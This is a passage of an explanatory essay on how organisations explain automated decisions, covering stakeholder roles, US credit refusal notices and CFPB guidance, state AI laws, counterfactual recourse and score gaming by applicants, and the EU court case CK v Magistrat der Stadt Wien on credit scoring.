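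Another company explained credit models for lenders. Before a launch, risk analysts used Shapley values to check that the model relied on the same features a human would. The lenders' support staff could also use the values to answer customers, in sentences such as "55 per cent of the decision was due to your age". But Bhatt and colleagues write that end users were not yet shown these values as the reasoning behind an output, so an applicant probably had to ask. A risk analyst who learns from the sentence about age that the model relies heavily on it can stop the launch, whereas the applicant can't change her age, though she might have grounds for a complaint.

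The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow. When the insurer let it run, it kept returning a few very unusual drivers who influenced everyone's premium. Three organisations worried that explanations could leak information about the model or the people in its training data. Explanations also often conflicted with experts' judgement, sometimes because the model had picked up a spurious correlation. This last reason is much weaker, because if an explanation correctly shows that a model relies on a spurious correlation, the fault is in the model, and the affected person has more reason than anyone to know about it.

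The paper gives few counts and relies on people's descriptions of their own employers. Most of the organisations that already used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanation than the average company. Other companies were therefore unlikely to be telling affected people much more.

### Practice since 2023

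Companies have since become more organised about explanation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, an August 2026 review of research on how companies work, reports that in numerous studies since 2023, explanation looks more like a deliberate and repeatable practice and less like the project of a single team. German practitioners, for example, described formal requirements from regulation, clients, risk management and internal ethics policies. The review also reports that practitioners may misread or distrust the analyses they get. But a formal requirement doesn't settle who receives the explanation, and these findings don't show that affected people now receive more.

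*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system that handles about 4.2 million transactions a day. Compliance officers and regulators need records that let them reconstruct any decision to block a payment. Fraud analysts need to see quickly which features raised an alarm to decide whether to override it. Data scientists need to find groups of false alarms, for example at one type of merchant. The paper's figures for accuracy and the frequency of fraud imply that the system would flag about 3,900 transactions a day, of which about 1,100 would be legitimate. The people who made those 1,100 payments are not one of the three main groups whose needs the paper lists, and would have to rely on a customer service agent for an explanation.

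This may be a reasonable arrangement. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats explanation as teamwork, in which people with different expertise work out what happened and a human intermediary explains it to those affected. The intermediary can answer follow-up questions, which fits Miller's view of explanation as a conversation, but needs an accurate explanation to pass on and enough time to understand it.

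### The argument from roles

No single explanation of a decision will serve everyone, so a company has to know who is asking before it can choose one. People usually ask because they have something to do. An engineer has a model to repair, whereas an applicant has to decide whether to complain, pay off a debt or try another bank. A statement that answers the engineer's question can leave the applicant's unanswered, as the Shapley values did under the two lending rules in the first section. So although one could read the findings of Bhatt and colleagues as a complaint about secrecy, companies would not solve the problem simply by showing everyone what the engineers see.

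Researchers have proposed several ways to classify the people who ask for explanations. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines six roles by each person's relation to the system. Creators build or own it. Operators put data in and receive the output, and executors make the decision. Decision-subjects are the people the decision affects, data-subjects are those whose records trained the model, and examiners audit or investigate the system. For a loan, the operator is the employee who deals with the applicant, and the executors are the senior staff who decided what the lender should do with each score. Separating these roles is useful because the employee may not know why the senior staff chose that rule. The data-subjects are earlier borrowers, who may not know that the lender trained a model on their records.

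*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), by some of the same researchers, instead groups people by motive. Developers want applications that work, theorists want to understand neural networks, ethicists want fairness and accountability, and users want to know how to act on an output. This grouping explains quite well why researchers talk past one another, since the first three groups write nearly all of the literature. It is less useful for deciding what to tell someone, because when an insurer uses AI to price policies, its director, staff and clients all count as "users".

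Preece and colleagues also suggest that developers and theorists care more about how a system works, while users and ethicists care more about what it does, though they admit this may overgeneralise. They conclude that post hoc explanations often suit users and ethicists.

This pairing seems too neat, because a refused applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know how the model reached it.

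*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) divides stakeholders into five classes: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Langer and colleagues searched more than 100 publications for what people are supposed to want from explanation, and listed 29 aims with the classes likely to hold them. Most of the publications claim that explanation helps with these aims but don't test the claim. Where a publication named no class, Langer and colleagues assigned one, mostly by common sense. Besides security, which all five classes share, users have 13 aims and affected parties have three (fairness, informed consent and morality), all of which regulators share. Contesting a decision is not on the list, which probably reflects who wrote the publications.

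Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that roles conflate what people know with what they need. A doctor and a patient may both be "consumers" of a diagnosis, but they need different explanations because they know different amounts of medicine. The researchers therefore describe knowledge separately from needs. It can be formal, practical or personal, and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. For example, a loan applicant who has never heard of a decision tree may know from experience that lenders avoid her neighbourhood.

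They then list seven objectives that people in any role might have: to improve a model, check that it complies with rules, act on its output, justify that action, find out how it uses their data, learn about a subject, and contest a decision. A lawyer or an activist may want to contest a decision as much as the person it affects, and a patient may spot an error that the developer missed.

This rough outline of the main needs starts from the five classes of Langer and colleagues and fills them in with objectives like these.

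| Who asks | Typical question | What the answer is for | Explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the model go wrong on these cases? | Repairing the model or its data | Feature attributions across many cases, checked by changing the inputs |
| Professional user | Should I rely on this output for this person? | Accepting or overriding it | The main factors in the case, and how reliable the model is on similar ones |
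| Deployer | Does the system do its job at an acceptable cost and risk? | Adopting, changing or withdrawing it | A global account of the model, with its error rates and limits |
| Affected person | Why did I get this decision, and was it right? | Correcting an error, contesting the decision or obtaining a different one | The facts that decided the case, and changes within her power that would have been enough |
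| Regulator | Does the system follow the rules, and can the deployer prove it? | Approving it or ordering changes | A global account, and records good enough to rerun past decisions |

A regulator's needs are harder to meet than they look. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an explanation produced during an investigation should match the one given at the time of the decision, which is difficult if the model has kept learning since.

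### What people wanted to know when researchers asked them

The affected person's row is based largely on what researchers assume she wants. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let people ask their own questions. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, each about one of two systems. One was an algorithm that the Austrian employment agency had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work from facts such as age, education and nationality. The agency never put it into operation. The other was a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people at home.

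Fifteen participants were people such a system might affect, mostly job-seekers and pensioners. The other nine were job counsellors, care workers and a doctor. Each had to vote on whether to adopt the system, as if in a small referendum. Before voting, they could question a researcher for 15 minutes, then for another 15 with a list of questions AI practitioners had suggested in earlier research.

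They asked 187 questions about the system's technical details, 89 about its use and 43 about its data. Schmude and colleagues count another 69 about its background, although their figures for the separate topics add up to 78. The large number of technical questions is a little misleading, because participants asked many of them only after seeing the list. But they also asked without prompting about errors and limitations, and about which facts the employment algorithm considered.

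Eighteen questions were about why anyone wanted to introduce the system, and most of these concerned the employment algorithm. No one can answer these questions with LIME, SHAP or counterfactuals, because the reasons for buying a model aren't in the model. The agency would have to give those reasons, and it might be unwilling to do so.

One exchange shows how an explanation can help someone judge a system. A counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant as an input. The researcher said it measured how many jobs were available, but also stood in for where the job-seeker lived. The counsellor called this discriminatory and later voted against the system. She could not have learned what the input meant from a number for its importance.

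After the interviews, nine participants were more confident in their decision, but only four thought they understood the system better and six thought they understood it less. This could mean that explanations make people confident without informing them, or that some participants had discovered how much they didn't know, as one job-seeker said she had. The study measured only people's own ratings of their understanding, so its results can't distinguish between the two.

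Only six questions were about how the system would treat a particular case, although several participants wanted to know about their own. The participants were voting on a system that had not yet decided anything about them, so the study is better evidence of what the public wants to know before a system is in use than of how much affected people, such as refused applicants, care about individual decisions.

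### People who don't fit their role

The participants' questions also depended heavily on the system. Of the 31 questions about practical operation, such as whether one could shower with the device, 30 were about the wristband. Of the 31 questions about which inputs the system used, 28 were about the employment algorithm. This difference could not have been predicted from a label such as "affected person".

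People in the same job differ too. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) examined what people in a factory wanted from an explainable model. They all preferred a transparent model if it performed practically as well as an opaque one. If it didn't, their preferences depended on the individual as well as the job. Process engineers would need to analyse the full model, although a director had expected only data scientists to want to.

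One person can also have several roles. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient makes the decision when a system recommends a treatment, since the doctor proposes it and the patient consents. The patient then needs what the table lists for both the professional user and the affected person.

These cases count against using people's roles to fix in advance what they may see. They weaken the underlying argument less, because it depends on people having different questions, not on any particular list of roles. An organisation can use a table of roles to make a first guess, which it should then check by asking. Bhatt and colleagues recommend much the same, including asking people what they would need to understand, trust or contest an output.

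### When the deployer and the applicant want different things

Asking people what they need won't help if the organisation doesn't want them to have it. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well. Whether this is a good reason for secrecy depends on the model. If an applicant pays off her debts because the lender told her they were decisive, she has become a better risk and the lender has lost nothing. But if the model gives higher scores to people who apply during office hours, because such applicants repaid more often in the past, she can apply at noon without becoming any more likely to repay. The lender then has a real reason to keep quiet, although she also has good reason to object to being refused on that basis. Fraud detection is a harder case because an explanation that helps an honest customer may also help a thief.

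The deployer may also want an explanation to do something that the applicant doesn't want. Langer and colleagues list acceptance of the system among the aims of deployers and regulators. A letter could serve the lender's aim of acceptance well by leaving out whatever refused applicants might challenge.

The advice to "fit the explanation to the audience" is therefore incomplete. The explanation has to fit what the recipient is trying to do, and a deployer with other interests may not provide that voluntarily. Tomsett and colleagues expect the system's owners to decide how much each role gets to see.

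### Different explanations of the same model

Explanations of the same rule can differ in content and detail to suit different audiences, and all of them can be true. Take the lender that approves a loan only if both income and debt are acceptable, and an applicant who fails on both. The developer can see the whole rule. The loan officer can learn that the applicant fails both conditions, and the applicant can learn that she would have to fix both. A regulator can learn how often the rule refuses people in different groups. But if the lender tells the applicant that reducing her debt would be enough, that explanation is false, however well it suits her.

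Preece and colleagues propose keeping the versions consistent by combining them into a single explanation with three layers. In their example, a system that recognises wildlife labels a picture "gorilla". The bottom layer shows which parts of the picture led to the label, and is tied to the model's internal states. The middle layer names the gorilla features in those parts. The top layer uses further examples to show that the system does not label pictures of people as gorillas. Each person can open the layer she needs, and each layer is linked to the one below, so she can trace a simple statement back to the model. The links don't guarantee that the statement is faithful, because the upper two layers are still post hoc and a mistake at the bottom would carry upwards.

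Expert review of an explanation can't replace this kind of check. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated expert judgement as the standard for explanations, and that some had experts review explanations before users saw them. An expert can judge whether a reason makes sense in medicine or lending, but the model may have used a reason that makes no sense. The heat map of the cheek detector highlighted the mouth, so it looked wrong. If the map was accurate, a reviewer who rejected it as implausible would have hidden the fault in the model.

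## A refused loan in the United States: reasons the applicant can use

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. Since 1976 it has also required them to tell refused applicants why they were refused. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which is the responsibility of a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

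A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving her complete application. If it refuses her, it must send its reasons or tell her how to get them. It must give the specific, principal reasons, so it can't just say that she missed the qualifying score or failed its internal standards. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must include it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

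But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The CFPB doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) draws on court decisions and a Senate report to describe the purposes of the notice. It is harder for lenders to discriminate when they know they must explain their decisions. Applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct wrong information the lender relied on.

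### From points to reasons

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard that adds up points for five inputs and approves anyone with at least 200. An applicant scores 170. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose her reasons. The lender can compare her points for each input with the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. In either case, the reasons are the inputs on which she falls furthest below that average.

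| Input | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 | 85 | 25 |
| Share of card limits in use | 25 | 45 | 20 | 48 | 23 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 38 | 18 |
| Recent applications for credit | 30 | 28 | −2 | 34 | 4 |
| Income | 35 | 24 | −11 | 30 | −5 |
| Total | 170 | 202 | 32 | 235 | 65 |

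If the letter gives two reasons, a lender that compares the applicant with people who barely passed will list "share of card limits in use" and "length of credit history", while one that compares her with all applicants will list "payment history" and "share of card limits in use". Both letters are accurate and both methods are acceptable, but the first letter would not tell her that she trailed other applicants most on payment history.

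A model built from hundreds of decision trees has no points to compare, so a lender needs a feature attribution method such as SHAP to get numbers it can rank. This is close to the old practice. For a scorecard, if the software treats the inputs as independent, the Shapley values measured from the average applicant are the shortfalls in the last column with their signs reversed. Choosing a baseline for SHAP therefore means choosing whom to compare the applicant with. However, attributions for a complex model are usually estimates, whereas a scorecard's points are the model itself.

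### Complex models and the two circulars

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing a loan, even if their models were too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender that couldn't give such reasons could not lawfully use the model. In an endnote, the CFPB added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

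The CFPB publishes a sample notice with boxes to tick, such as "insufficient number of credit references provided". In Circular 2023-03, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), it told lenders not to rely on this checklist if the reasons listed weren't the real ones. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, for example, a lender that ticked "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably be breaking the law.

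FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University to test whether explanation tools could identify the right reasons. They published the results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They tested tools from seven companies and open-source methods on credit models ranging from simple to complex. Some tools reliably identified inputs that mattered to a model's decisions, even for the complex models. No tool was best at every task, and the results depended on how well the tool suited the model and how people used it.

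These results are evidence against the view that nobody can explain a complex credit model accurately enough for a notice. A lender still can't assume that its own tool works, and has to test it on its own model.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars as guidance from 12 May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Its reasons were that it was cutting back enforcement and now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on businesses. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center counts 67 withdrawn documents in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and points out that the CFPB didn't question the content of any of them in the notice. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews new federal rules for Congress, also treated the guidance as withdrawn in *Consumer Financial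 Protection Bureau* (2025).

The CFPB's website doesn't make it clear that the agency withdrew both circulars. In July 2026 it still displayed the 2022 circular in full, with no mention of the withdrawal, and the page for the 2023 circular carried only a notice that the content had been archived. There was no sign by then that the agency had reinstated either one.

Lenders must still give reasons for refusing a loan, because the Act and Regulation B require it. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises an April 2026 rule that changed other parts of the regulation. The version in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended from 21 July 2026, still includes the section on notifications. A lender that uses an opaque model must therefore still give accurate reasons, though it may have less cause to fear that the CFPB will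 check them.

The April rule could make the reasons less useful because it removed the "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group more than others, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. An applicant might suspect from her letter that "age of automobile" stands in for a protected trait. She can still complain of intentional discrimination, but the CFPB no longer accepts that the Act covers unintended effects.

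### New duties in Colorado and California

Colorado has added duties that cover important decisions, including those about lending, jobs, housing and insurance. These duties are set to start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay them.

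Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a deployer to write to the affected person within 30 days if automated technology materially influenced a decision against her. The letter must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and tell her how to find out which system it was and what kinds of personal data it used. She can ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction doesn't cover predictions or scores, so she could correct a wrong income figure but not the risk score. The deployer may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so.

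The bill requires the person who reviews the decision to have access to the principal factors behind the system's output. It doesn't expressly require the deployer to tell the applicant those factors, though the state's attorney general must adopt rules on the content of the letters by 1 January 2027. The federal notice is therefore the better source of reasons for a refused loan, while Colorado law gives her more ways to challenge the decision. A lender can combine the federal and Colorado notices in one letter if the letter meets both sets of requirements.

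California's rules on automated decision-making technology also apply to businesses from 1 January 2027. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, businesses must notify people before using the technology, answer their requests for information about it and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The rules apply where the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, so a system can fall outside them if a person who can understand the output reviews it and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's law may still apply to such a system if its output materially influenced the decision.

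California's rules may not help a refused borrower much. They were made under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on financial privacy. That information includes much of what a bank holds about a loan applicant.

### Stated reasons and counterfactual advice

The applicant who scored 170 needs another 30 points to reach 200. Suppose the scorecard gives 55 points to anyone who uses less than a tenth of her card limits, and this applicant now gets 25 for her card use. Paying off most of her card debt would add the 30 points. A counterfactual explanation would include this, but a letter that named "payment history" first might lead her to work on that instead. If a year without missed payments added 15 points and her longer credit history another 3, she would have only 188.

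Reasons are sometimes more useful than counterfactual advice, though. If an applicant who has never missed a payment sees "payment history" given as a reason, she can tell that her file contains a mistake. Advice to pay off her cards would conceal the mistake, and following it could cost her thousands of dollars. Counterfactual advice takes the lender's data and rules as given, so it suits someone who accepts the decision and wants a different one next time. To contest the decision, an applicant needs to know what the lender relied on.

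In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024) studied lending and found that choosing reasons by SHAP or LIME can highlight inputs that would not get the applicant a better result, and can give reasons to people who have no way of changing the outcome. They propose ranking each input by its responsiveness, the probability that the person could get the desired outcome by changing that input alone.

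Suppose the scorecard has four better bands for card use, worth 33, 40, 48 and 55 points, and the applicant could reach any of them. Only the 55-point band would get her the loan, so if each band counts equally, the responsiveness of card use is ¼. The responsiveness of payment history and length of credit history is zero over the next year. The ranking now begins with card use, which she can change.

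But looking at one input at a time misses combinations of changes. After a year of regular payments she would need only 12 more points, and the 40-point band would take her to 203. An applicant who had to change both her income and her debt, as under rule A in the first section, would get a responsiveness of zero for each and might conclude that she had no chance.

### Hidden assumptions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that both kinds of explanation share a weakness. Each picks out a few inputs and leaves out the rest, and whether those few help the applicant depends on facts about her life and the lender's future conduct that are not in the model.

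One assumption is that a change to an input corresponds to something a person can do. But a higher income often requires a new job, which may cut the length of employment that the same lender scores. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example in which the connection helps the applicant. A bank approves a loan if

$$\text{salary}+5\times\text{balance}\ \geq\ 225{,}000.$$

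An applicant with a salary of \$75,000 and a bank balance of \$25,000 scores 200,000, short of the 225,000 she needs. If she changes only one input, she needs a salary of \$100,000 or a balance of \$30,000. But in the example her balance rises by 30 cents for every extra dollar of salary, so a salary of \$85,000 would bring her balance to \$28,000 and her score to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. A counterfactual that ignores this link overstates the raise she needs, giving \$25,000 instead of \$10,000.

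For this calculation, the bank must know how one input affects another. The bank can't learn this from the credit model, which only has to predict who will repay.

The burden a change would place on the applicant is also hard to judge from data. The distance measure that Wachter and colleagues proposed counts a change in an input as small if that input varies widely among people. Incomes vary widely, but a single parent who already works full time may still find it hard to earn more. A change can also affect more than the loan. The applicant might clear her card debt by emptying her emergency savings, and her score would rise if it didn't take savings into account.

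A lender could give an applicant better advice if it knew more about her circumstances. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, because an explanation meant to respect her autonomy would then require the lender to pry into her life or decide what is best for her. If the lender doesn't ask, it still has to choose which of many true statements to send her, and that choice gives it considerable power.

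The advice also assumes that the model will stay the same while she follows it. If she pays off her cards to reach 200 but the lender has raised the pass mark to 205, she will fail again. Counterfactual searches look for the smallest change that works, so they tend to leave people just above the pass mark, where a small change in the model is enough to get them refused.

*On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (Pawelczyk, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measures how fragile recourse advice can be when a deployer has to update its model because people have asked it to delete their data. Removing as few as two records from the training data could invalidate up to 95 per cent of the advice that popular methods had produced.

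This is a worst case, because the researchers looked for the records whose removal would do the most damage. An ordinary deletion request would usually do much less. But a lender that retrains its model on another year of loans changes far more than two records. The figure is a good reason not to present the nearest counterfactual as a promise, though it doesn't measure how often advice fails in practice.

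A lender could advise applicants to aim some way past the threshold, which would make the advice safer but harder to follow. It could also promise to approve anyone who makes the recommended change within, say, a year. The lender would then bear the risk of a change in its own model, which seems fairer, since the applicant can't predict or control that change. But the promise would need conditions, because otherwise the lender might have to lend to someone whom newer data show to be a poor risk, or whose circumstances have worsened in other ways.

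### Whether applicants would game the score

Lenders often object that people who know the reasons will learn to manipulate the score. The usual reply is that a sound score improves when applicants make changes that lower their risk. An applicant who pays off her debts, as in the last section, becomes more likely to repay a loan.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (John Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes such changes from gaming by their causal effects. An improvement affects the quality that the decision-maker wants to predict, while gaming affects only the inputs. In the United States, for instance, people can pay to become an authorised user of a stranger's old, well-managed credit card. The card may then appear on their credit file and make their history look longer, but they are no more likely to repay a loan than before.

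An applicant can raise her score through the same input either by improving her finances or by gaming the score. For example, she might lower her card balances by spending less or by moving the debt to a new personal loan. Her card use would improve equally in either case, but a score that also counted the new loan would differ between the two. A lender can therefore reduce gaming by choosing its inputs well.

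A lender can't tell from repayment records alone whether its score rewards real improvement. Miller, Milli and Hardt prove that anyone who designs a model to reward improvement has to solve a difficult problem of causal inference. Past borrowers with low card balances may have repaid because they were careful people, and someone who lowers her balance after reading a refusal letter may not be as careful. A sound score does reward real changes, but a lender can't assume that its own score is sound just because it has predicted well so far.

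The risk of gaming also depends on what the lender discloses. A list of reasons names inputs without giving thresholds, while a counterfactual tells applicants how much an input would have to change, which is more useful both to honest applicants and to those who want to manipulate the score. Regulation B requires only the reasons, but the official commentary allows no exception for reasons that applicants could exploit. A lender worried that applicants will game an input can remove it from the score, but as long as that input is a principal reason for a refusal, the lender must include it in the letter.

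## A refused phone contract in Vienna: what European law requires

American lenders must give reasons for a refusal whether or not software made the decision. In the European Union, the duty to explain comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since 2018, and depends on how the organisation made the decision. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law allows it, or she has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, she can contest the decision, give her side and insist that a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

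For years it was unclear what those six words required. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, answered the question in February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because it thought her credit standing was too poor. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CK wanted to know how the company had reached its assessment.

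CK learned very little. According to the passages of the judgment on datenrecht.ch, a website on data law, the scoring company gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It later claimed in the proceedings that it had rated her an especially good credit risk, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, thought it highly likely that the company's account was untrue. Alternatively, the operator might have misread a good score or set a very strict limit. CK couldn't tell which had happened, so she didn't know whether her dispute was with the operator or the scoring company.

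### An order that nobody could enforce

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information. The company appealed and lost. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court gave it two weeks to explain the logic or give adequate reasons why it couldn't. The company sent her nothing more and maintained that its algorithm was a trade secret.

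CK then asked the City of Vienna, which enforces such rulings, to make the company comply. The city refused in January 2020 because it thought the company had already told her enough, although the city had no power to reopen that question. She appealed to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien, which had to write an enforcement order that left no doubt about what the company must do. The 2019 ruling gave little detail beyond the wording of the GDPR, so the court appointed a university professor as an expert and asked him whether the order could be made specific.

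He thought it could. His February 2022 report covers both what the company should tell CK and how anyone could check that it was true.

### A formula and a hundred other customers

The expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list every fact about CK that went into the rating, give the number assigned to each, and supply a simple formula that turned those numbers into her result. For each fact, the company would also have to state the lowest and highest possible number, and the point at which a slight change in the fact would have changed the number.

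To see how this would help her, suppose the score is the plain average of three values, each between 0 and 10, and the operator accepts anyone who scores at least 6.

| Input | Her data | Her value | Neighbouring band | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 to 34 | 5 | 35 to 44 | 6 |
| Time at current address | Under 2 years | 6 | 2 to 5 years | 9 |
| District | A | 4 | B | 8 |

Her score is (5 + 6 + 4) / 3 = 5, so the operator refuses her. "We weighted your data equally" is true of this formula, but she can't act on it. She can work out from the table that the next age band would have raised her average only to 5.33, which would not have helped. Two years at her address would have raised it to 6. If she has lived there for four years, the company's records are wrong, and correcting them reverses the refusal. She can also see that her district got the lowest of the three values, and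 may want to argue that nobody should judge her by where she lives.

But a careless or dishonest company could send her a formula it had never used, since it's easy to write one that gives the right answer for a single person. The expert therefore wanted a list of at least 100 other people's scores, calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The company would document all of these in the same way, or only the 25 or more that the court chose. The company would have to explain every score that didn't match its stated formula, and if doubts remained, an expert would get access to its systems.

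This is in effect a demanding test of fidelity, because the formula has to reproduce people's exact scores, not just who was accepted. A false formula might still pass if two inputs nearly always go together. The test also assumes there is a simple formula to disclose, as there is for a scorecard.

Eight days after receiving the report, the Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU. Among other things, it asked whether information is meaningful only if the affected person can check that it is true, and what should happen when checking it would expose trade secrets or other people's data.

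### The dispute over a right to explanation

Legal scholars had been arguing about the same provisions since before the GDPR took effect. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR gave people no such right.

Wachter and her colleagues base much of their case on where the GDPR mentions an explanation. Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals state a law's purposes and are not binding by themselves. The binding text of Article 22 lists human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to contest the decision, but not an explanation. The phrase "meaningful information" in Article 15 also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data. At that stage the organisation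 usually hasn't decided anything, so it can only describe how its system works in general. The researchers inferred that Article 15 also requires only a general description, even though a person can use it after a decision.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is rarely a programmer, and that the test should be whether it lets her exercise her rights. They also doubted that one can separate an explanation of a system from an explanation of its decisions. If a model always returns the same output for the same inputs, a full enough account of the model, together with her data, also explains her result.

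That last argument is convincing for a points score but less so for a black box, which can be impossible to understand even when fully disclosed. Their argument from purpose is stronger. Someone who knows only how a system works in general can't discover that it has the wrong address history for her, so she can't effectively contest how the system used it.

Wachter and Mittelstadt denied that the law required explanations, but in the same year they and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations that companies could offer anyway.

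### Whether a credit agency decides anything

CK faced another difficulty, because Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score and it was the operator that had refused her. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, relied on this distinction in a case the CJEU decided in December 2023. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision.

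The CJEU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, sums up the test as whether the score largely guides what a third party does and so significantly affects the person scored.

Otherwise applicants could easily be left without an explanation, because the lender that makes the decision doesn't know how the score was produced, and the agency that does know hasn't decided anything. The test still requires establishing in each case how heavily the lender relied on the score.

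### What the Court required

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) does give people a right to an explanation. The central requirement, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, is that a company explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach a result such as a credit profile. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Much like Selbst and Powles, the Court reasoned from the explanation's purpose, which is to enable the person to put their side and challenge the decision.

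A company must explain an automated decision even if its system is complicated. It can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court decided that an algorithm alone is not sufficient, but it did not decide that an applicant may never have it. The ruling therefore doesn't rule out the expert's proposal, since his formula was to be simple and to come with a table of values.

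The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. This amounts to a counterfactual explanation, and for the invented score it might read "two years at your address would have been enough". That is true and CK could act on it, but she wouldn't learn from it that the company also scored her on her district. A company that gives a counterfactual must therefore also disclose which data it used. The American notice has the opposite weakness, since the company names the factors that counted but need not explain how they counted.

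The words "actually applied" are important for post hoc methods. A company that sends an applicant LIME's coefficients describes the procedure it applied only as far as LIME's approximation matches the real model near her case, so the company needs evidence of that match. CK's case did not raise that problem, because everyone assumed that Dun & Bradstreet had a formula and was keeping it secret.

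### Who checks that the explanation is true

The CJEU's second answer to the Vienna court dealt with trade secrets and third parties' data, according to the academic blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law (2025). If a company believes an explanation would reveal either of these, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

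Ljubiša Metikoš, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, has criticised the judgment for weakening independent checking. An applicant who receives only a short plain-language account can't ask a statistician of her own choosing to check whether the model works that way. If the details go only to a judge or an official, she depends on that person having the skill and time to find a discrepancy, and she may not know what to ask them to look for.

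Still, there are good reasons for this arrangement. The expert's test required the scores of 100 other people, who have privacy rights against both CK and the company. A court can examine their records without passing them on, or pass on only part of them. It can also appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did, and the expert could run the comparison in private. The judgment therefore allows the kind of check the expert designed, but gives the affected person no right to carry it out herself.

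Most people will never get as far as a court, and Metikoš's criticism applies most strongly to them. CK's dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year, and more than five years passed between the 2019 ruling in her favour and the judgment in Luxembourg. The CJEU only interprets the law, so the case then went back to Vienna. As of October 2026, no later ruling by the Vienna court on what the company must give her appears to have been published.

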